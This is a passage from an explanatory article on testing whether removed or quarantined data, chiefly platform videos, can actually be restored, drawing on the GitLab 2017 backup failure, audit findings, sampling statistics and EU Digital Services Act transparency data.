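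Thirty days is long enough to keep temporary files, because if a program still needs them, the problem will show up quickly. It is probably too short for the drafts. Baude noticed his loss after lunch because Claude reported it. Without that report, he might not have opened notes for a yearly course until he next taught it. Keeping the 400 drafts for a year would cost the group very little. If the cleanup were meant to erase personal data that somebody had a right to have erased, the group should keep the copies only long enough to check that the agent deleted the right files.

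## Testing that preserved material can be recovered

The human rights group's saved drafts, like a platform's quarantined material, are useful only if they open when someone asks for them. Somebody outside the team that built the quarantine should test this, because engineers tend to test their own systems for the failures they have already thought of. The tester should assume that a copy is missing until they have restored it.

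### How GitLab's backups failed together

GitLab runs a site where programmers store and discuss code. On January 31, 2017, one of its engineers was repairing a second server that held a live copy of the main database. The engineer meant to empty that server's data directory but emptied the main server's instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the command deleted about 300 gigabytes before the engineer stopped it. The company had four ways of copying the database.

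| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon storage | No files. The export program was meant for an older version of the database and stopped with an error each time |
| Daily disk snapshots at Microsoft's cloud service | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Live copy on the second server | Engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily snapshot for loading a test system | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

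By luck, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot for the test system about six hours before the accident. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system's disks were slow. The test system's copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other services of changes, so the engineers had to recover those separately. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

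If three backup methods each failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together only once in 1,000. But GitLab's failures were related. The company had left disk snapshots off because it assumed the other methods were sufficient, and nobody was responsible for testing the daily export. One trial restore would have shown that the storage was empty.

A troll had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, and the company accidentally scheduled the employee's account for removal. Erasing the employee's data added to the load that broke the live copy. GitLab's planned repairs included changing its spam process so that removing a user would no longer mean permanent deletion.

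### How often restores fail

The best independent figures come from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks between 2019 and 2022 that victims had reported to the Dutch police or taken to a security company. Of the 287 victims with backups and a known outcome, 122 (43%) could recover everything, 87 (30%) part and 78 (27%) nothing.

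These attackers look for backups and delete them, so ordinary restores probably fail less often than restores after an attack. The figures are more relevant to a quarantine that an intruder might attack.

Government auditors have found that many organisations don't know how often their attempts to restore data fail. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Data Backup and Disaster Recovery* (2020) reports that state agencies usually had backups but did not consistently test whether they could restore critical data. None of the four agencies audited fully met the state's requirements. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Disaster Recovery of IT Systems* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of the applications and services on the state's recovery list did not require a recovery plan or a yearly test. The department responsible disagreed with that finding.

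Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar analysed 775 million jobs run by backup software in *Getting Back Up* (2016). They found that most errors came from misconfiguration, as GitLab's did. Bhadkamkar worked for a backup vendor's research lab, and the study counted errors in backup jobs, which are not the same as failed restores.

### Six measures

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Items with a complete copy in quarantine | All items that the moderation log lists as removed |
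| Exact restoration | Files that come back with the hash computed at upload | All files requested, including any that staff can't find |
| Time to restore | Hours from the request to a checked, usable copy | Not applicable; report the median and the slowest 5% |
| Metadata | Required fields that come back with the right values | All required fields that existed at removal |
| Holds | Held items that staff can still restore | All items that requesters asked the platform to hold |
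| Destruction on schedule | Expired items that nobody can recover from any copy | All items that fell due without a hold |

A platform could score perfectly on the first five measures by never destroying anything, so an auditor also needs the sixth. The last column matters as much as the middle one. If the platform calculates its restoration rate only from files in the quarantine, the rate leaves out files that never arrived there. The list of holds should come from the people who requested them, because the platform's own list will omit any hold it failed to record.

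*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Facebook built to delete users' data correctly, and gives a figure for destruction on schedule. Of about 12 billion deletions that finished on one day in July 2019, 99.99999% had taken no more than 90 days, which leaves roughly 1,200 that took longer. But the sample includes only finished deletions, so it would miss any that were permanently stuck. An auditor should start from everything due for destruction on a given day and check what is left.

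Testers should search for previews, comments and index entries as well as the video, because deleting the main file can leave these behind. For about three months in 2019, Instagram's developers could create new kinds of links between stored records without specifying how to delete them, and they forgot to specify this for 56 of the 70 new kinds.

### The tests, in order

Testers upload clips of their own, much as the BBC did with footage from Ukraine, but with the company's agreement. They use ordinary-looking accounts and don't tell the moderation team which ones. Before uploading each clip, they record its hash, caption and embedded location. The clips should vary in length and language, and the platform should remove some by hash matching, some by classifier and some at upload. To test hash matching, the company can add harmless clips to its banned list, so no reviewer has to watch anything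 violent.

Weeks later, a colleague requests the clips through the channel a prosecutor would use, giving only places and dates. Suppose the platform removed 380 clips and returns 370 exact copies, six playback versions and nothing for the other four. The exact restoration rate is 97.4%. If all six playback versions came from clips longer than ten minutes, the engineers can look for a fault in how the system handles long clips.

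The testers also place holds on some of the planted clips and let others expire. After the deadline they request all of them, and only the held ones should be recoverable. If several parties share the keys to an escrow, they can practise opening files with planted clips without exposing anybody's private video.

Planted clips are few and recent, so the testers also need a *restore drill*, a planned test in which staff recover stored material and compare it with the original. They draw a random sample from the tombstones, because a sample drawn from storage can't include a missing file. Someone who did not build the system follows the written instructions to restore the files to an isolated machine, so that nothing reappears on the site.

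The drill should include a large request, because restoring one file quickly doesn't show how long 2,600 would take. In July 2018 Facebook discovered a bug that had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. Each video consisted of many separate records, and after the deletion nothing showed which ones belonged together. More than ten teams spent 70 days on the recovery. By October 2019 Facebook had a system that logged those connections, and two people used it to restore about 17,000 Instagram photos in roughly ten days.

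The 2018 bug ran for 100 days before anyone found it. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report that some videos were lost because their backups had expired by then. If backups last 90 days, a quarterly drill could come too late, while a monthly one leaves about two months to find and repair a fault.

Next, a program runs a fixity check, which recomputes files' hashes and compares them with the stored ones. It covers far more files than staff could restore by hand, but it can't replace the restore drill, because an encrypted file still matches its stored hash after somebody has lost the key.

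The testers then simulate closing an account that has live posts, quarantined posts and posts on hold. When the platform closes the account, all the posts and the account details should survive. When the owner deletes a second, similar account, the owner's deletions should go through on schedule and the posts on hold should stay. Each account should include a video that appears in two posts, because the Facebook bug erased videos that belonged to both a temporary record and a permanent one when the temporary record expired.

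The final test, suggested earlier, is to try to destroy dummy files in quarantine with the moderation system's own credentials. The testers also try to overwrite the files, shorten the retention period, lift a hold and delete an encryption key. This test comes last because the testers will need a working restore if an attempt succeeds. The system passes if it refuses every attempt, the files still open afterwards and an alert reaches a person. GitLab's export program emailed an alert whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they were not properly signed.

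### How many restores are enough

If a fraction p of the files can't be restored, the chance that n randomly chosen files all restore successfully is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is about 4.9%, so an auditor who sees no failures in 300 restores can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of restores gives approximately the same limit. The article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

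The table applies the rule to a platform that removes a million videos a day and keeps them for 180 days.

| Random restores without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Videos that could still be unrecoverable, out of 180 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 18 million |
| 300 | 1% | 1.8 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 180,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 18,000 |

At 20 megabytes each, 3,000 videos take up only 60 gigabytes, so a large platform has little reason to stop at testing 300. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

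A rare category needs its own sample. Suppose 0.5% of the removed videos have captions in Tigrinya, and a fault makes every one of them unrecoverable. A random sample of 300 removed videos would include one or two of these on average, but 22% of the time it would include none, and the platform would pass the test. To establish that fewer than 1% of the Tigrinya videos are lost, the auditor has to restore 300 of them.

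Failures also come in groups. If the platform encrypts each day's removals with one key and loses the key for one day out of 180, a random sample of 300 videos misses the loss 19% of the time. Testing two videos from every day requires 360 restores and always finds it.

### What outsiders can check now

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular figures, including removals, appeals, the use of automation and the speed of action (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). These figures don't show whether restoration works. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the act's first two years, about 30% of those that users contested internally (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), but a reversed decision doesn't prove that the post came back intact.

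Platforms must also send a statement of reasons to a public EU database whenever they restrict a post. The fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema* include the upload date, the date the restriction began, the rule or law the platform relied on, and whether software detected the post and made the decision. Outsiders can use these fields to calculate how quickly a platform removes violent videos and how often no person was involved. Platforms may leave the language field blank, which makes it hard to check removals in Arabic or Tigrinya separately.

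The database has separate labels for "removal of content" and "disabling access to content", but neither shows whether a copy survives. It has no field for the retention period, a hold or the date of destruction. A restriction can have an end date, but leaving that blank means only that the restriction is indefinite. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database doesn't contain the posts themselves and suggests that researchers who need them apply for access under Article 40 of the act.

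The statements may not stay online long enough either. According to the FAQ, the daily files remain available for 18 months, while the European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives five years. A watchdog that may need the list in ten years should download it now and verify it with the supplied checksums.

The database could still be useful for a restore drill. Each statement has an identifier that is unique within the platform, so an auditor could pick 300 at random and ask the company for the matching files. The company would have submitted the list before it knew which ones the auditor would choose. The drill could be part of the independent audit that the largest platforms already have to pay for every year. The Commission could also add fields for the retention deadline and the date of destruction, though platforms would have to update each statement later. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues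 similarly suggested an interface showing what a platform deletes and when, so that security researchers could look for data that should have been deleted.

The default rulings described earlier are common. According to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 7,000 cases without seeing the content and about 3,000 after reviewing it. The centre's May 2026 report says that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube had sent the centre no content at all and blamed the centre's lack of privacy safeguards. An auditor needs to know whether a platform could not provide the content or would not, so a drill should record "not found" and "withheld" as separate results.

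### Acceptance checklist

An outside auditor should accept the system only if all of these are true:

- Every planted clip that the platform removed has a tombstone and a complete copy.
- At least 300 random restores, and 300 more from each listed conflict, match their upload hashes and include the required metadata.
- Staff can meet a request for 2,600 videos within the time the platform promises.
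- Closing an account erases nothing in quarantine.
- The moderation system's credentials can't destroy, change or unlock a quarantined file, and a person receives an alert about each attempt.
- Every item on the requesters' own lists of holds still opens.
- Nobody can recover expired items that had no hold, even from backups.
- A named person repeats the drills more often than the backups expire and publishes the failures.
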